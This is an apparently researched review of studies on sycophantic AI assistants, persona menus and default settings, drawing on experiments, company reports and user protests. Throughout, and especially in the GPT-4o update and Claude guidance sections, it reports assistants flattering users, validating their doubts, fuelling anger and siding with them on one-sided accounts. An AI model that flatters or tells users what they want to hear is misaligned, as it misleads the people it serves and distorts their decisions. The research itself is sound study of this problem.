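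*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version made people's opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging version made opinions less extreme by 2.28 points. These effects are hard to compare with Cheng and colleagues' results because converting them into d requires the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the validating version's effect on extremity would be d = 0.13.

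The third experiment tested which part of the conversation changed people's opinions. Some validating and challenging chatbots provided facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Among people whose chatbot gave facts, those who talked to a validating one ended up with more extreme opinions than those who talked to a challenging one. The researchers found no difference when the chatbots didn't give facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

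If this holds for personas, a user could enjoy praise without becoming more extreme, as long as the assistant still mentioned the facts on the other side. Participants generally thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones were highly biased. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

### Three weeks of advice

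The experiments above measured people right after a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants who could try three assistants mostly chose the agreeable one, and they also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant talked to it 12 times about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which people might be about to do something unwise, because agreement could do the most harm there.

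The agreeable assistant differed clearly from the neutral one on only one of the four main outcomes. People usually prefer to ask friends and family for personal advice rather than an AI, and this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable assistant (d = 0.19). The agreeable assistant had no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them (d = −0.08), on their intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or on how favourably they compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06).

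People with the agreeable assistant were less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral assistant (d = 0.20). They didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers think friends seem less satisfying compared with an assistant that always appears to understand. People with the neutral assistant felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the agreeable assistant the gap was only 0.13 points. A statistical analysis linked the narrower gap to the lower satisfaction but can't establish which caused the other.

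An earlier experiment by the same team had consistent results. After one conversation, people who had talked to an agreeable assistant expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their problem than people who had talked to a neutral one (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26), which may keep them from hearing a friend's objection.

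The agreeable assistant also gave more self-centred advice, and people said they were more inclined to follow it. But they weren't significantly more certain of their views than people who used the neutral assistant. There was little sign that agreement had made people arrogant or withdrawn, even though the researchers had picked topics where harm should have been easy to find. Small effects after three weeks could grow over a year or fade as the novelty wears off.

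### Compared with what?

The measured effect of an agreeable assistant depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose people's average confidence that they are right about a quarrel is 4.3 out of 7 if they talk to no one, 4.4 after talking to a neutral assistant, 4.5 after an agreeable one and 3.5 after a challenging one. The agreeable assistant would raise confidence by a full point compared with the challenging one, but by only 0.1 compared with the neutral one and 0.2 compared with no assistant. Most of the one-point difference would come from the challenging assistant making people less confident.

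Cheng and colleagues compared approving answers with disapproving ones, so we can't tell how much of their one-point effect came from approval and how much from disapproval. They tried to write neutral answers, but participants often read these as approval, so the approving assistant might not have seemed very different from a neutral one.

Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence for this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to an agreeable assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's point of view. Blame and apology are different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that part of the effect on amends came from assistants that told people they were wrong.

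The measured effect of a validating chatbot can depend heavily on what it is compared with. In the gun control experiment, the validating chatbot increased extremity by 2.7 points relative to a chat about pets, but the difference would be about 5 points relative to the challenging chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together, compared with no chat at all.

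The next table compares the effects for which d is available. A positive d means the outcome was higher with the agreeable assistant.

| Study | Compared with | Outcome | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, one conversation | Disapproving assistant | Feeling in the right | 0.64 |
| Cheng and colleagues, one conversation | Disapproving assistant | Willingness to make amends | −0.26 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | Neutral assistant | Effort expected to be understood by a friend, partner or relative | 0.18 |
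| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Neutral assistant | Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Neutral assistant | Intellectual humility | 0.01 |

The largest effect comes from the comparison with a disapproving assistant, as we would expect if the choice of comparison affects the result. But the outcomes also differ, and people's sense that they are right in a particular quarrel is probably easier to change than their satisfaction with their social lives.

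We know less about how agreeable assistants compare with no assistant. In the three-week study, people without an assistant answered surveys only at the start and end, while the others also answered questions every week. The published difference in social satisfaction is between people who used the agreeable assistant and people who used the neutral one, so the agreeable assistant may have made people less satisfied with their friends, or the neutral one may have given advice that improved its users' friendships.

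The most relevant comparison for someone choosing a persona is with the default. Some evidence suggests that defaults have been about as agreeable as assistants that researchers designed to be sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' approving assistant endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment with 557 people in which an ordinary chatbot inflated their confidence about as much as an openly sycophantic one. People who received unbiased feedback were five times as likely to discover the right answer.

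Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes another experiment, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot. People enjoyed the ordinary and validating chatbots about equally, and the two prompted about the same amount of thought. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more, but enjoyed the conversation less.

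The gun control experiment is an exception, because GPT-4o without special instructions didn't make opinions significantly more extreme, although the validating version did. An ordinary assistant may give both sides of a well-known political dispute but support a user against an absent partner. If so, choosing an agreeable persona would change political answers more than relationship advice, where the default already tends to agree. A challenging persona could noticeably change both.

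### Repeated use and personalisation

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an assistant affects people more when it has more information about them. They had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no information about the person.

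People felt closer to the assistant each day and found it more competent and useful, but these increases were about the same for all three versions. Personalisation had no significant effect on closeness, regret about sharing information or the number of impossible suggestions people accepted. People whose assistant had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), and the rate at which they revealed personal details in their messages rose faster.

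On the first day, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalised versions (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with a profile). The version with memory had nothing stored yet, so the instructions to personalise its answers may have put people off. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all three groups, so a single conversation would have been misleading about how people respond to a personalised assistant.

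By the end of the study, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. People in the memory group and the group without personalisation had also become less comfortable asking humans, while those whose assistant had a survey profile had not. The researchers suggest that the survey profile made the assistant seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend. Everyone used an assistant, so the study can't show how people's comfort would have changed without one.

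Akbulut and colleagues also describe a longer trial, by Kirk and others, that varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship, which affected people's attachment to it. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend, but did not change its appeal or their social and emotional health. In both trials, giving the chatbot more information about the user had little effect. Neither trial was designed to test whether months of agreement from an assistant that remembers everything would have a larger effect.

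### When sycophancy might help

Most of these experiments looked for harm. According to LaMontagne, the MIT researchers Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are also looking for cases where sycophancy leads to better decisions. They suggest that an unsure person may ignore good advice if it sounds harsh, while someone who already relies too heavily on AI may need less encouragement.

We can work out when this would help with the earlier example of a house that its owner thinks is worth £400,000 when the evidence suggests £350,000. Suppose a blunt assistant says £350,000, but the owner moves only a fifth of the way towards that figure. The owner's final estimate is

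400,000 − 0.2 × 50,000 = £390,000

If the assistant adds praise but still says £350,000, any increase in the owner's trust brings the owner's estimate closer to the evidence. If it says £380,000 to please the owner, the owner has to move more than halfway towards that figure to end up with a better estimate than the blunt assistant produced. Changing the answer can help only if it makes the owner much more willing to listen, and it can only do harm if the owner would have trusted the blunt assistant completely.

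In this example the assistant is right, but praise would also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer, and the gun control experiments suggest that they may not notice a biased one. The MIT team plans to measure people's confidence before they get advice, and to vary the praise and the accuracy of the answer separately. It has not yet reported results.

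## How people use persona settings and rival assistants in practice

AI companies can see which personas their users choose, but they publish almost nothing about it. None appears to have released figures on how many people change a persona, write custom instructions or adjust a warmth control. We also don't know whether people who adjust that control ask for more warmth or less. The closest available evidence comes from numbers companies released for other reasons and from what users do in public.

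### How many people change anything

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT use by topic, subscription plan, region, age and type of first name, but not by persona. When OpenAI expanded its presets in November 2025, company executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to a large number of settings. The post cites internal research but gives no figures.

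The one hard number comes from OpenAI's explanation of the goblins: the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. That is a share of responses, not of users. If people who chose Nerdy used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, they made up 2.5% of users. If they were enthusiasts who used it three times as much, they made up only about 0.85%:

share of responses = (3 × 0.85%) / (3 × 0.85% + 99.15%) = 2.5%

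Nerdy was one of seven presets besides the default. If each had been as popular as Nerdy, the seven together would have produced 17.5% of responses, but Friendly may have been much more or less popular. Nerdy's share also has little to do with flattery, since OpenAI's hidden instructions for the preset described a playful mentor who promotes critical thinking.

ChatGPT users once had a menu for choosing between models, and Willison (2025) inferred that few had used it to upgrade from GPT-4o. He based this on figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave just after GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Daily use of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of subscribers to the paid Plus plan. People had previously needed to choose a reasoning model, whereas GPT-5 could switch to reasoning by itself.

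People may have had good reasons not to use that menu, because reasoning models are slower and many questions don't need them. But if so few subscribers chose a more capable model, most users probably didn't look for a different personality either.

### An update that users liked in trials

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April.

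Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. In such tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how they use the assistant. These users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

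Users' preference for OpenAI's update may not show that people choose flattery, because the update included other changes they could have liked, such as better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI hasn't published how many users took part or how strongly they preferred the update. Conlon and Schwardmann varied only the level of sycophancy and found no demand for more of it.

A commentator quoted by Fortune suggested that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate constant flattery. That would explain why the update did well in trials and badly after release. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study is some evidence against this, because people felt increasingly understood by the agreeable assistant. Most users may also have continued to like the update while a minority disliked it intensely. OpenAI says it monitored feedback over the weekend after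 the release, but it hasn't said what share was negative.

The episode is better evidence about how training shapes assistants than about which personalities users choose. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse. Ratings can therefore affect everyone's assistant, even if hardly anyone would choose a flattering persona from a menu.

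In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also argued that a single default couldn't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that one student told OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

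Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and about 6% did both. Some people mainly objected to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai argues that this loss turned private complaints into a collective protest. If so, some protesters wanted GPT-4o to be available more than they wanted to use it. But Lai's evidence is that certain kinds of wording tended to appear together, which can't establish the cause.

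Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort the posts. About 40% of the intelligible posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. The table shows how common each reason was among those posts. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
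| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's manner or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11% |

These categories don't separate warmth from sycophancy. A user who wrote about trust might have missed feeling understood or missed being told they were right. OpenAI had also withdrawn the most flattering version of GPT-4o in April, so people in August were asking for a less sycophantic version. The protest is good evidence that some people become strongly attached to an assistant's personality, but weaker evidence that they want it to flatter them.

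### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Wu found that posts with the hashtag peaked around the retirement. This time OpenAI went ahead, although it let business and education customers use GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

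The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o or something like it. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o after August. If, hypothetically, 5% of users had been paying subscribers, 0.1% of all users would have been 2% of those who had the option. OpenAI didn't give the actual breakdown. Wu also notes that, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whatever the user had selected. This made GPT-4o less useful to the people who valued it most for emotional support.

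Some people who wanted warmth had probably also found it in newer models. OpenAI said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped those models' personality, and it pointed to the Friendly preset and the warmth control as replacements. A user who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 with warmth set to More would not be counted in the 0.1%. The number of people who made that move would be a much better guide to demand, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

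OpenAI also chose which figure to release, and used it to justify a decision it had other reasons to make. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* reports that the company was facing several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o.

### Why a protest is weak evidence about most users

Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. Simo put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 800 million in November 2025, so there was about one protesting account for every 128,000 users. Most people who missed GPT-4o presumably never posted about it. If half of ChatGPT's users were active on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 400,000 people, over 60 times the number of protesting accounts.

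People with strong feelings are much more likely to post, which can make a rare opinion look like the usual one. Suppose 2% of an assistant's million users love the old version, and 5% of those people post about it. The other 98% slightly prefer the new version, and one in 10,000 of them posts. Then 1,000 people who love the old version would post, compared with 98 who prefer the new one.

posts for the old version = 1,000,000 × 2% × 5% = 1,000

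posts for the new version = 1,000,000 × 98% × 0.01% = 98

About 91% of the posts would support the old version even though 98% of users preferred the new one. The hashtag makes this mismatch worse because it is also a slogan that few people happy with GPT-5 would have used.

The same caution applies to people who complained about flattery in April. They too chose to speak up, and we don't know how many others were enjoying the compliments. The protests in April and August show that some ChatGPT users strongly dislike flattery and others strongly dislike coldness, but not which group is larger or what everyone else wants.

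### Asking Claude for guidance

Conversations are a better record of what people do than protests, because they include users who never complain. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About a quarter of these requests concerned health, another quarter careers, 12% relationships, and 11% personal finance.

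Another Claude model then judged whether the answers were sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. For example, Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

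Relationships were a much more common subject than spirituality and accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic guidance (12% × 25% = 3% of guidance conversations, out of 9%). As a share of everything people discussed with Claude, sycophantic guidance was rare:

6% × 9% = 0.5%

That is about one conversation in 200. But the sample included only one conversation per user, so the share of users who have received sycophantic guidance at some point may be much higher.

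The researchers also found that people pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Pushback included criticising Claude's first assessment and adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it.

A user who pushes back may be correcting a mistake rather than seeking agreement, for example if Claude ignored their partner's apology. The 21% could also leave out many people who wanted agreement, because those who got it straight away had no need to push for it. But most people who asked about relationships accepted Claude's answer or continued without challenging it, even though Claude usually didn't flatter them.

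More frequent pushback can't explain much of the sycophancy in relationship advice. If pushback added 9 percentage points to the risk in every area, the 6 extra points of pushback would raise the rate by about half a point:

0.06 × 9 = 0.54 percentage points

The gap between relationship conversations and the overall average was 16 points. Either pushback has a far stronger effect in relationship conversations, or something else explains most of the gap. Anthropic suggests that Claude has difficulty staying neutral when it has only one side of the story, which would lead it to take the user's side even if the user never asked it to.

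Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships, based on the ways users had pushed back. When tested on continuing real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships. The rate also fell in other areas. Anthropic can't say how much of this came from the new training, since other things changed between the models. It also didn't report whether people liked the less sycophantic answers, which would have been more direct evidence of what people want.

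All of these figures come from a company studying its own product and using its own model to make the judgements, although staff checked a small subset by hand. Claude's users are also unusual. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), only 6% of American adults said they ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini. People who want an assistant to agree with them may already use another one.

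Transcripts can't show what people did after the conversation. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned that they had also turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources. The share who did so is probably higher, because people have no particular reason to tell Claude.

People also seek guidance from assistants other than Claude, though this is a small part of what they use assistants for. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and 13% used them for news, though some people may have done both.

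### Choosing a fact-checker on X

On X, people can publicly ask an AI system whether a post is true. Most ask Grok, which belongs to the same company as X, but they can also ask Perplexity, an AI search service. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message people sent to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator.

For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected nearly 1.7 million English requests for fact-checks from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both assistants were available on X, so the politics of X's users as a whole can't explain this difference. This is the clearest evidence outside the laboratory that people with different politics choose different assistants.

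It is much less clear that Republicans chose the assistant that agreed with them. Both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts, so Republicans who preferred Grok were choosing a fact-checker that often ruled against their own side. They may have expected more agreement from Grok than they got, trusted it because of Musk, or just used the bot they saw other people using.

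The choice of assistant could still affect the answer. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and one called it true while the other called it false 13.6% of the time. Neither was clearly more accurate. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time.

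In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Knowing that a fact-check came from Perplexity had no such effect.

Public requests are odd evidence, because a person who tags Grok under a stranger's post may want to embarrass the stranger more than to learn anything. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. A language model classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the queried posts to be true, so it disagreed about half the time with people who asked because they doubted a post. But some people may have asked because they liked the post and wanted support for it, and it is often impossible to tell their motive from the request.

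People can also choose partisan chatbots. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used political quizzes to test two chatbots from conservative social media companies. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited conservative sources but scored as liberal, probably because it runs on Perplexity. A conservative who chose Truth Search to avoid liberal answers would have been using the service that Democrats preferred on X. Brookings doesn't report how many people use either chatbot.

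Most Americans who use chatbots probably aren't choosing them by party. Only 8% of adults told Pew Research Center that they ever used Grok. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, even though opinions of its maker, OpenAI, have come to differ by party. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Stray and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT's ordinary answers were more popular with liberals, so people's opinion of a company can evidently differ from their opinion of what its assistant writes.

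Pew's figures for individual chatbots add up to 116% of adults, so some people must use more than one. Someone could ask Grok about politics and ChatGPT about a family quarrel, and each service would have a record of only one of those conversations.

### What people say they want

Simo's account of OpenAI's research is the fullest company statement on what users ask for. Some want very direct and neutral answers, and others want empathy and conversation. Most want both at different times, for example more empathy about health and more directness when searching for information. Simo adds that they want a single assistant that adapts its tone to the subject, rather than several personas. If that is right, many people who never open the persona menu may be waiting for the assistant to adjust by itself, and their inaction doesn't mean they like the default.

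OpenAI hasn't published the questions, the number of people it asked or the results. No independent survey seems to have asked a representative group of users how much agreement they want and then checked which settings they use. The international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, in which people named truthfulness most often, comes closest to asking how much agreement people want. But people can value truthfulness and still enjoy an answer that takes their side. Simo acknowledges that what people ask for in the moment can differ from what they want over time, and jokes about being tempted to edit a husband so that he always agreed.

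Individual users differ in how they respond to flattery and which settings they choose. Caddy (2026), in *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, describes disliking an assistant's constant praise and then meeting people who loved it. The person quoted in the title recognises the flattery and likes it anyway, so a clearer label would not put them off. Komando recommended setting every characteristic to Less, while TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* describes choosing a preset called Listener and also telling ChatGPT to be talkative, to make it feel warmer. Technology writers know about these settings because of their job, so their habits are a poor guide to other people's.

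Two commenters on Simo's post wanted nearly opposite things. One saw ChatGPT as something like a friend and said its emotional support had made them more patient with other people. The other wanted consistency from tools and "pushback in humans", and used Gemini when they wanted an AI to object. A company that saw only the second commenter's ChatGPT settings might wrongly conclude that this person disliked criticism, because it wouldn't see them using Gemini to get it.

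People can also avoid flattery by how they ask. *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a study that Evelyn Jonas presented at a conference in June. About 50 Germans who were sceptical of nuclear power watched a video in favour of it, then researched the subject with ChatGPT and any other tools they wanted. The video made them angry and alarmed, which gave them the kind of motive to seek reassurance that Festinger described.

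Only a small share of the prompts from Jonas's participants asked for arguments on one side. More than half were neutral, because participants expected ChatGPT to confirm their views and wanted to prevent that. Just over half of ChatGPT's answers were ambivalent about nuclear power. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people asked chatbots more one-sided questions than they typed into a search engine. People may have learned since then that assistants tend to agree with them. But Jonas's participants also knew researchers were watching, and people might be less careful alone at home.

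Despite their caution, half of them asked ChatGPT for further sources but barely skimmed what it gave them, and only a few checked its answers against sources they had found elsewhere. Afterwards they felt less angry and alarmed, and more confirmed in their views, even though they had tried to avoid confirmation. They saw slightly more benefits in nuclear power after the video, and still did six weeks later. Talking to ChatGPT neither strengthened nor reversed this change. The study had no comparison group without ChatGPT, so some of the anger may have faded simply with time.

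## Defaults and menu design

A company that offers several personas also has to choose a default. If few users open the menu, as the limited figures suggest, the default affects far more conversations than the menu does. Most research on defaults is about pensions, organ donation and purchases, so it applies to AI assistants only by analogy.

### How much defaults matter

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 participants. In each, some people got an option unless they declined it, and others got it only if they asked for it. People were much more likely to end up with the option when it was the default (d = 0.68). For yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged 27 percentage points.

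The size of the effect varied widely. The default clearly increased uptake in 46 of the comparisons, made no clear difference in 10 and reduced uptake in 2. Effects were larger for purchases and smaller for environmental choices, perhaps because people have weaker preferences about products. Most users probably don't have strong views about an assistant's manner either, so they would tend to keep a default persona.

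A default is a kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to pick any option. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults averaged 0.62. But the smaller studies had suspiciously few negative results, which suggests that some failures went unpublished.

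*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed the same data with a method that estimates and corrects for publication bias. The overall average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether the true average was zero. When the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, the average for this group was 0.23, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one.

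In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got overall averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but they named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their pessimism about nudges.

The corrected averages have problems too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction models assume true effects are spread evenly above and below the average. Most published effects are small and positive, and a few are large. When fitted to this pattern, the models imply that many studies in which nudges backfired are missing. Those studies may exist, but the pattern could also arise because most nudges do little and a few do a lot. The statistics blog Data Colada argues that an average of such different nudges is meaningless, corrected or not.

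The evidence on defaults is more relevant to a persona menu than the average for all nudges, and it is stronger. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias and concluded that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they note that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

Their meta-analysis compared only opt-in and opt-out defaults, so it can't show what people do when they have to choose without a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ donation experiment that tested this. When donating was the default, 82% of participants agreed to donate, compared with 42% when not donating was the default. When there was no default and everyone had to answer, 79% agreed. Most people were evidently willing to donate, and the 42% figure reflected the form's default more than their wishes. Similarly, a company can't conclude that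 users like its default persona just because few of them change it. White also warns that more recent studies have found smaller and less consistent effects.

### Why people keep the default

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they take it as advice, or because they feel they already own it.

Changing a ChatGPT preset takes only a few taps, but users first have to know that the menu exists and suspect that another preset would suit them better. To see which reasons for keeping a default mattered most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Effects were larger when the default looked like advice or like the status quo, by about 0.3 for each point on the rating scales. Effort made no clear difference, but few of the experiments varied it much. In real life it can vary widely. For example,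 Chileans could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

People treat a default as advice when they assume that whoever set it had their interests in mind. OpenAI describes its default style as clear and neutral, which sounds like a recommendation for anyone unsure what to pick. People who distrust the company are less likely to accept its advice, and the complaints about flattery in 2025 may have made some users trust it less.

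People who feel they own a default judge other options by what they would lose by switching. This probably makes an agreeable default harder to leave than a candid one, because few people will miss criticism, but someone who gives up an agreeable persona misses the encouragement immediately. The benefit of switching to a candid persona, such as avoiding a bad investment, may come months later or go unnoticed.

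*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't seem to weaken it, but that nudges work better when people already want the option. A company could therefore explain openly why its default personality is candid and still expect most indifferent users to keep it. Users who strongly want comfort would be more likely to switch.

### An example with 100 users

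Suppose an assistant has 100 users and two personas, one candid and one agreeable. Ten users open the menu and choose a persona, and the other 90 keep the default. Suppose also that 54.6% of those who choose want the agreeable persona, the share that picked the agreeable assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. This is only an illustration, because the experiment offered three assistants and nobody knows how many people would open such a menu.

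With a candid default, only the choosers who want agreement get it:

10 × 0.546 = 5.5 users

With an agreeable default, the 90 who don't choose get it as well:

90 + 10 × 0.546 = 95.5 users

If everyone has to choose at sign-up, 54.6 users get the agreeable persona. So the same people with the same preferences can end up with an assistant that agrees with almost nobody or almost everybody. The table shows the results if more or fewer of them choose.

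| Users who choose for themselves | Agreeable persona, candid default | Agreeable persona, agreeable default |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 99.1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 95.5 |
| 25 | 13.7 | 88.7 |
| 50 | 27.3 | 77.3 |
| 73 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| 100 (compulsory choice) | 54.6 | 54.6 |

In every row, the difference between the totals under the two defaults equals the number of users who don't choose. When few users choose, their preferences hardly affect the totals. If 70% of the ten choosers wanted agreement instead of 54.6%, the totals would be 7 and 97.

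In the row with 73 choosers, the gap is 27 users, which is the average effect of a default in the meta-analysis. A default persona could easily have a larger effect, because many users of an assistant may never see the menu, whereas people in a typical default experiment have the choice in front of them on a form.

The example assumes that equally many people open the menu under either default, but more might open it if they disliked the default. If a candid default annoyed 30 people into opening the menu, and 80% of them wanted agreement, 24 users would have the agreeable persona, still less than half the number under compulsory choice.

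Some users annoyed by a blunt default would leave for a rival assistant. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people were less satisfied with an accuracy-first assistant than with an ordinary one, so a company takes a commercial risk if it makes its default much blunter than its competitors'. Making the default slightly less flattering seems to carry little risk, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra flattery.

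Requiring new users to choose a personality also has weaknesses. They choose before they have a question in mind or know what the labels mean, and then keep that setting without thinking about it. A company could instead ask when someone first requests advice on a serious matter, but a person in the middle of a quarrel may be more tempted by the agreeable option than a new user would be.

### Changing what personas do

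Companies can also change the personas themselves or help users choose between them. Researchers have tested some of these ideas on assistants, but the evidence for others comes mainly from other fields.

| Design | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Keeping warmth separate from agreement | Experiments with chatbots |
| The same minimum of honesty in every persona | Tests of models, but not of how users respond |
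| Different settings for different subjects | An experiment on which chatbots people prefer for different tasks |
| A trial before choosing | Experiments with chatbots |
| Plain labels | Research on nudges that provide information |
| Periodic reminders | Research on nudges that help people follow through on their plans |
| An easy way to ask for the opposing case | A survey, and experiments in which chatbots raised objections unasked |

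The best evidence that an assistant can be considerate and still disagree comes from two experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel, described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*. In the experiments, 1,035 Americans discussed gun regulation, Ukraine, energy policy or the budget deficit with a chatbot that challenged their views. One version was blunt. Another hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's view and avoided flatly contradicting it. A third also paraphrased what people said and asked them questions. People who talked to the third version became less extreme in their opinions, less hostile to those who disagreed and more willing to talk to them.

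These results show that people can respond well to considerate disagreement, but not that they would choose it from a menu. The challenging assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment might have been more popular if it had first shown that it understood the problem, since people were drawn to the agreeable one mainly because they felt understood.

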